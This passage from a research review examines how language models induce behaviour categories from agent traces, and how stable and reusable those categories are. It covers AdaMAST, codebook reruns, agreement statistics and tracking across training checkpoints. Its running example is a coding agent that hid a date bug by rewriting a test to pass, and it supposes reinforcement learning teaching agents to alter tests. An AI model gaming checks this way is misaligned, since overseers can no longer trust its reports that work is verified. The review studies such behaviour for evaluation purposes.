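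Two other failures fell by the same amount with the fixed list as with the induced codes. Ignoring import errors fell from four to one, and skipping verification fell from two to one. Cemri and colleagues cite these drops as a sign that the gain is specific to the induced codes, but SWE-agent provides a better example, where "unclean patch contents" was the main failure in 13 runs without feedback and in none with the induced codes.

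In a further test on 133 questions about documents, the agent with induced codes solved 69, while the control agent, which had the same checkpoints but no taxonomy, solved 59. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

### Wrong codes, plain prose and raw excerpts

If the specific codes matter, codes from an unrelated domain should help less. In AdaEvolve searches on MMLU-Pro, the matching taxonomy led to 37.8% accuracy, one from TheoremQA to 35.6%, and one from Frontier-CS to 33.3%. Cemri and colleagues would predict this order, but the differences are small for a benchmark of this size. In their main experiment, the matching taxonomy led to 42.5% on the same benchmark, so results can vary more between sets of runs than between taxonomies.

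The codes mattered even less when a judge had to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The full system, AdaMAST-Judge, scored 8 to 15 points higher than the average single attempt, but it did at least as well when its codes were replaced with ones derived from OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems.

| Codes given to the judge | terminus-2 | claude-code | ForgeCode |
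|---|---|---|---|
| Induced from the same benchmark | 73.0% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Induced from OlympiadBench | 74.2% | 72.4% | 88.8% |
| Fixed MAST list | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |

The columns are three agent programs. The judge also uses 20 simple features, such as the length of a trace, and can learn to ignore codes that don't help. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that these features and the ability to ignore codes account for much of the result.

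They also tested whether the information needs to be in a taxonomy. For terminus-2, they gave the judge taxonomy text, a prose summary of failures, or raw excerpts from traces, each at 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The taxonomy and the prose summary both scored 72.3% at every length, and the raw excerpts scored between 72.3% and 75.3%.

In a similar test with AdaEvolve on TheoremQA, codes and raw excerpts both averaged 56.7% over three seeds, while prose averaged 61.1% because of one unusually good run. Cemri and colleagues call this a "format-null result" and conclude that the value lies in creating the vocabulary once and reusing it. That is reasonable, particularly since the prose summarized the same diagnosis as the codes and so may have kept what the taxonomy contributed. But if they are right, the benefit is mostly convenience and lower cost.

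The method of applying the codes can also make predictions worse. In another experiment, Qwen3.5 models predicted whether an agent's run had succeeded. When they had to check a TheoremQA run against every code before answering, their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 13 to 24 points. The models found real flaws in successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed.

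### Usable information and real units

A gain in these experiments shows that a description contains information a model can use. For example, the coding agent that hid its date bug by changing a test might well stop doing so if its prompt included "don't rewrite a test to make it pass". The instruction would work equally well if the category "rewrites test to pass" covered several unrelated habits, such as misreading the task, giving up and deliberately cheating, because it forbids the action they all lead to.

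Descriptions can be useful without being about behavior in the ordinary sense. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model extract recurring pieces of its own reasoning as named "behaviors", each with a short instruction. With relevant behaviors in its prompt, the model used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens without losing accuracy. The researchers attribute the savings to replacing slow derivations with quick procedural hints. Such hints can help a model, much as a formula sheet helps a student, without explaining how it thinks.

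A model can also display a requested behavior without benefiting from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning scientific experiments, explicitly told nine models to reason in four steps. The instructions changed how judges scored the reasoning, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and none of the nine differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The success or failure of an intervention is therefore only weak evidence for or against a category.

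*The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a category is a unit. The researchers clustered Qwen2.5 models' activations over whole answers and found seven candidate strategies. They kept a strategy only if describing it in a prompt, or showing examples of it, reliably moved new answers into the matching clusters. Five passed, and placebo instructions had almost no effect. These five categories at least correspond to something the models can do on request, although the clusters may still partly reflect wording.

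On problems where every initial attempt had failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved substantially more than making the same number of extra attempts with the usual strategy or with no instruction. This comparison accounts for the benefit of retrying, but it is still biased toward switching if Cui and colleagues picked the best alternative after seeing the results.

### Was induction needed?

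None of this requires the categories to come from the traces. In a blog post about a tool that labels failures with MAST, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) say that feedback based on this fixed list improved agents by up to 53% on downstream tasks. That figure is a best case, but it is far larger than any advantage of induced codes over the fixed list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building a taxonomy from one's own traces, but says that its sources for the procedure offer no controlled evidence that doing so improves an agent.

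Cemri and colleagues reply that a fixed list can't have specific entries for failures that depend on a system's roles or subject matter. For example, a general list would have no entry for a programming agent that chooses a greedy algorithm when the problem requires dynamic programming. A greedy algorithm takes the best immediate option at each step, while dynamic programming solves smaller subproblems and combines the results.

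The OlympiadBench search partly supports this. The role-specific code for bad coordination applied to a version of the system shortly before the search found a better one, in which the verifier raised the scores of promising answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. But general codes, such as failure to follow instructions, also preceded improvements, and one search isn't enough to establish which codes were responsible for them.

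It is also unclear how much the specific codes depend on the traces. On TheoremQA, taxonomies induced from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces led to accuracies of 60.0%, 60.0%, 50.0% and 56.7%, compared with about 46.7% without a taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a few traces are enough. But we would equally expect this result if the model could already list most of the likely failures without seeing any traces. Running the same search with a taxonomy written without traces would help distinguish these explanations.

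Cemri and colleagues say that AdaMAST "induces" a taxonomy, and they deliberately avoid "infers" because they don't believe a true taxonomy exists for it to recover. This position is sensible for people who want to repair agents, since two runs could produce quite different codebooks and both would be acceptable as long as the agents improved. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to report how often a model behaves in a certain way, because the answer could depend on which codebook they got.

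## Whether repeated runs find the same categories

If one run of the pipeline labels certain steps as rewriting tests to make them pass, a second run may put the same steps under "updates tests". How often a model appears to rewrite tests this way therefore depends on the codebook.

Stability is how far a procedure returns the same categories when the random seed, the data sample, the order of the data or the proposing model changes. Researchers have tested it in very different ways, and their results answer four separate questions:

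- Does the clustering recur, so that the same segments end up together?
- Do the names recur when a language model describes the same clusters again?
- Does another proposing model find the same categories?
- Can several annotators apply one finished codebook consistently?

A good result on one of these is only weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a program that sorts sentences by their first word will always produce the same groups, but two models might describe those groups quite differently.

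### Comparing two runs

If two runs sort the same segments into groups, a program can compare the groups and ignore their names. The Rand index is the fraction of segment pairs on which the runs agree, meaning that both runs put the two segments in one group or both keep them apart.

Suppose the first run groups six segments as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second run groups them as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six segments make 15 pairs.

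| | Together in run 2 | Apart in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together in run 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Apart in run 1 | 1 | 8 |

The runs agree on 2 + 8 = 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.67. This overstates the agreement, because any two groupings with several small groups will keep most pairs apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-E}{1-E}$$

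Here $R$ is the Rand index and $E$ is its expected value if the segments were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. Run 1 puts 6 pairs together and run 2 puts 3 together, so by chance 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs would be together in both runs, and 15 − 6 − 3 + 1.2 = 7.2 pairs would be apart in both. So $E$ = (1.2 + 7.2) / 15 = 0.56, and the adjusted index is (0.67 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.24. The adjusted index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

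The score is low mainly because the group {3, 4} takes one segment from each of the first run's groups. If the second run had kept {1, 2, 3} and only split the other group into {4, 5} and {6}, the adjusted index would be 0.71. A researcher can usually accept a split because merging the two parts restores the original category, but no merging of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} will recover the first run's groups.

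If the runs used different traces, they share no segments, so researchers compare the category descriptions instead. They embed the descriptions, pair the most similar categories and count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, so one broad category can't match several narrow ones.

Similarity scores need a baseline, since any two descriptions of agent behavior will have a fair amount in common. Similar descriptions can also apply to different segments. "Verifies the fix with tests" and "claims to have verified the fix with tests" would probably have close embeddings, but an agent that ran no tests could fit only the second. Researchers could check for this by applying both codebooks to a fresh set of traces and calculating the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of labels.

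### Retraining the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues tested this with the reasoning model ORZ-7B. They trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times, each with a different seed. They then paired the features between every two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.7.

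On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, and the mean similarity was 0.886. Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the rate of about 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large autoencoders. The difference is plausible because an autoencoder with only 15 features has to use them for the main ways in which sentences vary, while one with many thousands can divide up the finer detail in many equally good ways.

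But the 0.7 threshold may be too easy to pass. Even different features of the same autoencoder can have nearly parallel vectors in this setup, so many wrong pairings might pass too. The similarity between features that were not paired with each other would provide a baseline. The adjusted Rand index would be even better. Because all five runs used the same sentences, it could compare two runs by grouping the sentences in each run by their strongest feature and measuring how well the groups agree.

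The seed may also matter less than the researchers' choices, such as how many categories to use. The final taxonomy for ORZ-7B has ten categories, not 15. A ten-category and a 15-category taxonomy could each stay the same across seeds and still describe the model's reasoning differently.

### Renaming the same clusters

Lee, Queen and Zou tested the names of the seven ReasonOps operators, which group sentence openings such as "wait" or "let me check". They kept the clusters fixed and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 name and describe each one 30 times. The prompt always included the cluster's 12 most common openings, and only five example segments changed between attempts.

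They then embedded all 210 descriptions and compared them in pairs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with seven groups of randomly chosen segments, which had no function in common.

| Pairs of descriptions | Median cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same operator | 0.660 |
| Same random group | 0.565 |
| Different operators | 0.467 |

Descriptions of the same operator were more similar than descriptions of the same random group in about 69% of comparisons, so the names reflect something in the clusters. But about half of the gain over the bottom row also appears for the random groups. A model given mostly the same prompt tends to write similar descriptions, whether or not the segments belong together.

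The descriptions were also more consistent for some operators than for others. Two descriptions of Backtracking were almost always more similar to each other than descriptions of two different operators were. For Grounding, the least consistent operator, this was true in only about 61% of comparisons. A claim about how much "grounding" a model does therefore depends more on which description the reader gets than a claim about backtracking does.

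This test can't show whether the clusters would recur, because they never changed. Lee, Queen and Zou report that the clusters stayed qualitatively the same when they varied one filter, the limit on how common the words in an opening must be, between 1,500 and 3,000 words, but they give no measure of agreement. New traces from other models are a more likely source of change, because they could bring in other openings.

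### Coding new traces from scratch

Lu and colleagues reran all of AutoTraceGT, from open coding to the finished codebook, in 12 configurations that paired three datasets (Tau-Bench, Go-Browse and SWE-agent) with four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B). They ran each configuration three times on non-overlapping sets of traces, and each run continued until it met the saturation rule. This is a harder test than changing a seed, because each run derives its categories from different traces.

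| Pairs of codebooks | Number of pairs | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and model | 36 | Median 0.929, mean 0.923 |
| Different dataset, model or both | 594 | Median 0.791, range 0.57 to 0.94 |

Only 5% of the pairs in the second row exceed 0.901, so Lu and colleagues used this value as their threshold for high reproducibility. Each of the 12 configurations averaged above it.

These high figures apparently measure only the similarity between the codebooks' centroids. A codebook's centroid is the average of the embeddings of all its categories. Suppose one codebook has two categories whose embeddings point north and east, and another has a single category whose embedding points northeast. Both centroids point northeast, so their similarity is a perfect 1, even though the codebooks have no category in common.

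Something similar happened with real codebooks. Lu and colleagues made one SWE-agent codebook with the preference for merging, which had 20 categories, and one without it, which had 26. Their similarity was 0.957, higher than that of two typical reruns. Both codebooks were built from the same open codes, so their overall content was bound to be similar. But counting behaviors with the longer list will produce different numbers, and the similarity score doesn't reflect that difference.

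Averages are also poor at detecting the loss of a rare category, since removing one category in 20 barely moves the centroid. Runs on separate traces should disagree most about rare categories. A sample of 90 traces misses a behavior that occurs in 1% of traces about 40% of the time, so the probability that exactly one of two samples contains it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 48%. Even a coder that never overlooked anything would therefore often produce a category in one run and not in the other. Reducing this instability requires more traces rather than a better prompt.

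### Shuffling the traces

Lu and colleagues also tried three versions of the open-coding prompt on ALFWorld, each with the traces in two different orders. Each of the six runs produced 16 to 20 categories. The average similarity was 0.932 between codebooks from different prompts and 0.929 between codebooks from the same prompt but different orders. Reordering the traces changed the codebook about as much as rewriting the prompt, and about as much as using new traces in the main test (0.923).

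The order in which a coder reads traces matters because early categories affect how it categorizes later traces. A coder that first reads about an agent correcting a faulty test might create the category "updates tests". When it later reads about the agent that changed a test to hide its date bug, it can file that step in the same category. If it had read about the second agent first, it might have created "rewrites test to pass" and then added a separate category for honest corrections. AutoTraceGT's codebook manager merges new categories into old ones by default, which probably strengthens this effect.

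Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, used GPT-4.1 to label users' goals in conversations with chatbots and agents, rather than the agents' behavior. The model went through 250 conversations from each dataset and gave each one either an existing label or a new one. When the researchers shuffled the conversations, the model produced different groups.

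The exception was WebShop, a dataset of shopping tasks, where GPT-4.1 put every conversation under "Online Shopping and Purchase". This result is completely stable, but it can't be used to tell the conversations apart.

Soroka and colleagues then group conversations with a clustering algorithm, k-means. A language model summarizes each user's goal, and k-means sorts the embedded summaries into more clusters than necessary. The model describes each cluster from ten summaries inside it and ten outside it. It then compares the clusters with the most similar descriptions, two at a time, and decides whether to merge them. K-means uses all the summaries at once, so earlier conversations don't influence the clusters more than later ones.

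Two runs of this method gave very similar groups on three of the five datasets. The exceptions were two sets of conversations, one about insurance and one about programming. Soroka and colleagues suggest that both sets can be sorted in more than one sensible way. The insurance conversations, for instance, differ in both the task and the type of business the customer wants to insure.

Traces have the same ambiguity, since a pipeline can sort agent steps by activity or by the subject of the code, as Dar's two trees did. If a pipeline switches between two such groupings from run to run, neither is necessarily wrong. The researcher has to decide which one fits the research question and set up the pipeline to use it.

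### Changing the proposing model

AutoTraceGT's results across models are less reassuring than its results for a single model. Lu and colleagues measured how well codebooks by different models cover each other on the same dataset, and compared this with three baselines:

- codebooks for different datasets by any models;
- codebooks for different datasets by the same model;
- codebooks with randomly shuffled dataset labels.

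Coverage was higher than all three baselines on every dataset, and the shuffled labels matched it less than once in a thousand attempts. The coverage values appear only in a plot.

The comparison with the same model on other datasets is useful because it shows that the models don't just write the same codebook whatever they read. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a codebook for customer service will mention payments and one for software repair will mention edits. Two models can therefore beat it without agreeing on the boundaries between behaviors.

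Changing the model makes a clear difference, even on a measure that hides a lot of detail. The 594 pairs in the second row of the rerun test include 162 in which different models coded the same dataset. Only about 30 of the 594 exceed the threshold of 0.901, which is the average for reruns with the same model. Even if all 30 were among those 162, the other 132 (81%) would fall below that average.

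All four of these models also come from OpenAI. In a smaller test on SWE-agent traces, Gemini 3 Flash produced codebooks with a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 in GPT-5-mini's codebook. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that testing one non-OpenAI model on one dataset can't establish that the method works equally well across model families.

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) shows in more detail how models differ. The study used 668 interviews from one organization, covering six themes such as AI training and employee engagement. For each theme, the researchers gave eight models from five companies the same 15 interviews and the same instructions. The models had to cover the material with as few well-separated codes as possible, and no more than 30.

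This produced 48 codebooks. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15.0 codes per theme, and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25.0. For remarks about workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for how sustainable the workload is overall, working hours, causes of workload, time for recovery, and stress. GPT-4.1 had three codes, for intensity, task assignment, and switching between tasks. Someone who wanted to know how often employees mention long hours could read the answer directly from Claude Opus 4.8's codebook but not from GPT-4.1's.

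The models had to say whether each code had ordered levels, such as low to high satisfaction, and they disagreed about this too. On employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ordered levels to 15 of its 16 codes, and DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. Longer codebooks did not reliably cover more of the text. Opus's codes applied to 74% of the text and DeepSeek's to 66%, although Opus had about three fewer codes per theme.

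Tamme and colleagues had each model write only one codebook per theme. GPT-4.1's tendency to write short lists is probably real, since an average gap of ten codes across six themes is unlikely to be due to chance. But one run can't show whether GPT-4.1 would usually divide workload into the same three codes. A second codebook per theme from each model would have given a baseline for judging the differences between models.

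Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, repeated the creation step on software engineering ("SE") data. They ran two methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, five times with each of five models on 81 reports of unpredictable behavior in program-analysis tools. In TnT-LLM, a language model drafts the categories and revises them in batches. In CLIMB, an algorithm clusters the reports, and language models then name and arrange the clusters.

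They compared each result with a taxonomy that human researchers had made from the same reports. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst of five runs, as a range across the five models.

| Measure | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the human categories (0 to 1) | 0.03–0.16 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Similarity of content and structure (0 to 100) | 5–22 | 2–10 |

Clustering first was again more stable overall, partly because CLIMB fixes the number of clusters in advance.

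These ranges don't measure how much the runs overlap with each other. If the human taxonomy has six categories, and one run recovers three of them while the next recovers the other three, both runs have a coverage of 0.5 and the range is zero, even though they recovered none of the same categories. A narrow range therefore doesn't show that the runs agree, although a wide one does show that they differ. Nakashima and colleagues also chose their cheapest dataset for the repeated runs, because repeating everything would have cost about $2,300. It is the smallest of their eight datasets and the only one with a single level of categories, so the results for the others could well be less stable.

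### Does an overlap of 0.14 mean adaptation?

AdaMAST's taxonomies for six domains overlap little, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.14. Cemri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method adapts to each domain, but a method that wrote a different list on every run, regardless of its input, would also produce low overlap.

Running AdaMAST again on different traces from the same system would help show whether its taxonomies differ because of the domains or because of variation between runs. If two taxonomies for TheoremQA had a similarity of 0.70, the drop to 0.14 between domains would be due to the domains. If their similarity were only 0.20, most of the variation would be unrelated to adaptation. Cemri and colleagues argue for adaptation by comparing the 0.14 with other comparisons between domains, not with a rerun of this kind.

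The TheoremQA taxonomies derived from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces contain 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes, respectively. Even if all 13 codes in the shortest list were also in the longest, the similarity would be only 13/21, or 0.62. This isn't a true rerun, because the amount of data also changed, but it suggests that the baseline similarity between runs within a domain may be well below 1.

The result also depends on what counts as the same code. The TheoremQA taxonomy has "Premature_Reasoning_Truncation", for a solver that stops mid-calculation, and the taxonomy for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has "Premature_Termination". These two codes would seem unrelated if compared by name. When Cemri and colleagues reduced every taxonomy to a fixed set of general failures, such as looping or getting the format wrong, the average similarity rose from 0.14 to 0.50.

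Adaptation probably explains most of the difference. A method that named things at random would be unlikely to produce the same six system-level codes for both the science questions and the simulated marketplace. The domain-specific codes should differ, because an agent that answers mathematics questions can't fail at negotiating a price. Without a rerun, though, nobody knows how much of the 86% that differs would also differ between two runs on the same system.

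### Applying one codebook

Annotators usually agree more when they all use the same finished codebook. Tamme and colleagues had every model code all 13,166 interview passages three times with its own codebook and three times with the one Opus wrote.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A passage could have several codes, so they used a version that gives partial credit for overlapping codes. For example, if one run assigns only "working hours" and another assigns "working hours" and "stress", the two runs count as one third in agreement.

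| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Same model, its own codebook | 0.76–0.92 |
| Same model, Opus's codebook | 0.78–0.91 |
| Different models, Opus's codebook | 0.66–0.72 (average 0.69) |

Repeated runs of one model therefore agree considerably more than runs of different models, even when all the models have the same definitions. Running only one model three times would make the codebook look better than it is.

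The models were no more consistent when they used their own codebooks, and five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent when they used the one Opus wrote. This is mildly encouraging for pipelines in which one model writes the categories and another applies them. But the figures count two empty answers as agreement, and the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages without a code when they used their own codebooks. Some of those passages had no code because output was missing, not because the model decided that no code applied.

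Nakashima and colleagues also tested human taxonomies. When three language models assigned the software data to the most detailed categories, their agreement had an average alpha of 0.585 if people had written the taxonomy. The average was between 0.567 and 0.647 for taxonomies from TnT-LLM, depending on which model had generated them, and between 0.489 and 0.586 for those from CLIMB. So language models can apply generated categories about as consistently as human ones.

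Agreement was usually lower at the more detailed levels. On the dataset with the deepest taxonomy, TnT-LLM's alpha fell from 0.469 at the top level to 0.372 at the fourth. Studies that report agreement only for broad groups therefore tend to overstate how reliable their detailed categories are.

### Stable categories can still be wrong

If models made their mistakes independently, agreement between them would be strong evidence. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of misreading a behavior. With independent mistakes, all five would misread it only 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). But if they learned the same misleading association from similar training text, they could all misread it up to 30% of the time, and a stability test would count this as perfect agreement.

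Cemri and colleagues tested four copies of GPT-5.4 as well as the four different models that labeled the TRAIL traces. Comparing the two groups shows how informative agreement between identical models is. The table gives each group's kappa with the human experts, by the minimum number of annotators who had to report a failure for it to count.

| Annotators | One of four | Two of four | Three of four |
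|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |

The result for the copies changed much less as the rule became stricter, presumably because they mostly reported the same failures. The copies did better than the mixed group under the stricter rules, so their shared interpretation was often reasonable. But agreement among three copies adds little to the result from one. Tamme and colleagues make the same point about repeated calls to one model, which all share its training.

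Using several models helps only to the extent that the models differ. Lu and colleagues say their tests don't rule out biases that today's leading models share, and recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

A fixed dictionary, like shared bias, can produce the same mistake on every run. ReasonOps uses one, so it will mislabel the same deduction as Hypothesizing each time.

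Several models could also agree that the date-fixing agent "runs tests to confirm the fix", and repeated runs with new seeds, shuffled traces or another model might well produce that category each time. Someone would have to check the altered test to see that the category is wrong.

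## Following induced categories through training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers who label traces from each checkpoint can follow how often a behavior occurs over training. Gandhi and colleagues could do this with their four behaviors because the list never changed. Induced categories come from the traces, so when training changes the traces, the list of categories may change too.

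Suppose reinforcement learning gradually teaches a coding agent to alter tests, as the date-fixing agent did. A codebook from the first checkpoint would probably have a category for running tests but none for altering them. A new codebook at every checkpoint could include the altering, but the counts from different checkpoints would then refer to different categories.

### One codebook or several

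Suppose 20 of every 100 segments in early traces fall under "re-check". Later in training, the researchers write a new codebook that instead has "re-run code", with 12 segments per 100, and "re-read output", with 10. The total has risen only from 20 to 22, which is well within chance if each figure comes from 100 segments, but a chart of these categories would show one behavior disappearing and two emerging.

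The researchers can learn more by labeling the early traces again with the later codebook. The table shows two possible results.

| Category | Early traces, case A | Early traces, case B | Later traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run code | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| Re-read output | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 22 |

In case A, the new codebook just divides an old behavior more finely. In case B, the model has partly switched from rereading output to running the code again, a real change that the early codebook would have hidden.

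Freezing one codebook keeps the counts comparable and works while training is still under way, but it handles new behavior poorly. A growing share of segments that fit no category would be a useful warning of new behavior only if the annotator model is allowed to leave segments unlabeled.

Writing a new codebook at each checkpoint is more sensitive to new behavior, but matching it to the last one is difficult. If "re-check" splits into two categories at a later checkpoint, a one-to-one pairing of descriptions would match it with one and report the other as new. Labeling the same traces with both codebooks and seeing which categories overlap is safer. Since two runs on the same checkpoint can produce different lists, researchers also need a second codebook from one checkpoint to measure how many "new" categories appear without further training.

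The third design is to pool traces from all checkpoints and induce one codebook from them. The counts are comparable and the list can include late behaviors, but researchers have to wait until training ends, and pooling dilutes behaviors that appear only briefly. If a behavior occurs in 5% of traces at the last of ten checkpoints and nowhere else, it makes up 0.5% of the pool. A random sample of 90 pooled traces would miss it 64% of the time, compared with 1% for 90 traces from the last checkpoint. Researchers could avoid most of this dilution by inducing categories from each checkpoint separately, merging the lists and relabeling every trace, but this would take more work.

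Traces from different checkpoints are not directly comparable, whatever codebook is used. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so two checkpoints given the same task produce different histories. Suppose an early checkpoint makes 40 bad edits and undoes 20 of them, while a later one makes 10 and undoes 5. The count of "undoes edit after failures" falls by three quarters, but both checkpoints undo half of their bad edits. Researchers could divide each count by the number of opportunities for the behavior, or give both checkpoints the same unfinished trace and label only what they do next.

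### Multiple-choice and free-form training

Lee, Kim and colleagues used their six induced contrasts to study how reinforcement learning affects a model's reasoning. They had derived the contrasts from other models, so the contrasts were effectively a frozen codebook. Like the comparison of reinforcement learning with distillation, the experiment covers finished models, not successive checkpoints.

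They trained 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill on 100,000 examples per dataset. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. To test the effect of format, they used two versions of the same mathematics problems, one free-form and one with five answer options, four of which GPT-4o made up. To test the effect of subject, they compared the multiple-choice mathematics problems with multiple-choice questions on science and common sense.

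The format of the training data affected reasoning patterns with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of up to 1.5, while the effect of subject stayed below 0.2. For a label with two options, 1.5 corresponds to about 80% of one model's responses having a pattern against 20% of the other's, and 0.2 to 55% against 45%. On MATH-500, nearly 85% of the multiple-choice model's responses were "bottom-up", compared with about 15% of the free-form model's. When Lee, Kim and colleagues averaged the two models' weights in different proportions, the share of bottom-up responses moved steadily between the two values.

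A difference this large probably isn't noise, although a second training run for each format would have been a useful check. It is less clear which aspect of the format caused it. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that visible options encourage a model to compare them before it answers. But the options also change the reward, because a guess among five options is right one time in five, whereas a guess at a free-form answer is almost never right. During training, the models could write at most 2,048 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets no reward, so with five options it does better to stop and pick one. Deducting points for wrong choices, so that guessing gains nothing on average, would be a better control than showing the options but requiring the model to write out the answer. The model could still copy an option in that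 case, so the two effects wouldn't be separated.

Style may account for another part of the shift, because GPT-4o chose the labels after reading the free-form model's answers, which are longer and often use "wait". A long answer full of second-guessing could look less "immediate" or more "sequential" even if the method is the same. Rewriting both models' answers as plain statements before labeling them would show how much of the 1.5 remains.

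The effect of subject may have been small because the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. If that format pushes every model toward short comparisons of options, subject would make little difference, and it might matter more in free-form training. Because the codebook was frozen, the six contrasts include no separate category for eliminating options one by one, the most obvious habit that multiple-choice training could teach.

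### When the codebook changes with the system

Both the agent system and its codebook changed during Cemri and colleagues' 97-iteration OlympiadBench search with AdaMAST. The search rewrote the system's code but trained no weights, so any change in behavior came from new prompts, roles and connections between agents. AdaMAST revised the codebook's failure codes at iterations 29, 78 and 92, and their number fell from 36 at the start to 28 in the middle of the run and 16 at the end.

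By iteration 92, the judge no longer found 12 of the 28 mid-run codes in the traces. The severity-weighted total of failures fell by 23%, while the number of failures per iteration stayed about the same. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the search changed which failures occurred, not only how often.

That may be true, but the 12 codes are weak evidence for it. A code can stop firing because the system has improved or because a revision removed it from the list, and Cemri and colleagues use the word "retire" for both. They also count a code as retired if it never fires again before the run ends, which can easily happen with a rare code. Their comparison of firing rates for this run covers 36 iterations, so they apparently have labels for only those 36 of the 97. At that rate, about six of the last 17 iterations would have labels. A code that normally fires in one out of ten labeled iterations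 would have a 53% chance of not firing in any of those six.

The code numbers also change meaning between analyses. In the middle of the run, A.1 referred to a lack of progress and B.3 to a refiner that fails to improve an answer. In a later comparison of finished systems, A.1 is a violation of the output format and B.3 is a wrong answer from the checker. A plot of B.3 over the whole run would therefore combine two unrelated failures.

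For that comparison, Cemri and colleagues froze the final codebook and applied it to four systems on the same 655 problems: the starting system and three produced by searches that used free-form reflection, the fixed MAST list and the induced codes. Format violations were the main failure in 16, 17, 7 and 0 cases, respectively. These counts are comparable, unlike those from the run. But the codebook came from the search that produced the fourth system, so it may lack codes for failures peculiar to the other three. The code for a wrong answer from the checker applies to eight cases from the fourth system and none from the others, which is consistent with that possibility.

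Dar's system Taxi has a sensible way to track such changes. Once a user publishes a taxonomy, nobody can edit it, and any change creates a new version. Taxi numbers the versions of the data separately, so it can label new traces with an old taxonomy or old traces with a new one, as the "re-check" example requires.

Version numbers don't show when a taxonomy is out of date, and Dar warns that an old taxonomy can impose a "stale lens" on new data. How easily the user can notice this depends on how Taxi assigns steps to categories. With embedding clusters, every new step goes to the nearest center, however far away, so a new behavior just enlarges an existing category. Text patterns and decision models can leave a step unassigned, and a rise in unassigned steps would suggest that the agents have started doing something new.

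### Behaviors proposed from training runs

Few studies seem to use a model or an autoencoder to propose categories from traces produced during reinforcement learning. Some related work has a different purpose. For example, *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) analyzes search agents' traces to decide which behaviors to train.

The most thorough example is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. The model uses tool calls to send messages, give orders and keep a diary. Two training runs of 25 steps, one successful and one not, produced 6,400 traces and cost about $30,000 in total.

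They used two methods to propose behaviors that change over training. In the first, they ran the traces through a different model, Gemma 3, and broke down its activations with a published sparse autoencoder that has about 262,000 features. A program found the features whose activity in the agent's own text rose or fell with the training step. A language model explained these features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest. In the second method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game and then each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries. Both methods are versions of the pooled design, since they use traces from the whole run.

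To check the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed language-model judges two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five. The judges had to identify the earlier excerpt, first without a hypothesis and then with one. The table shows how many hypotheses significantly improved the judges' accuracy and the share that three developers of the game environment rated as helpful.

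| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Improved judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 |

The hypotheses that experts liked best did worst on the test. The test put them at a disadvantage because a slow change in strategy is difficult to see in 250 tokens.

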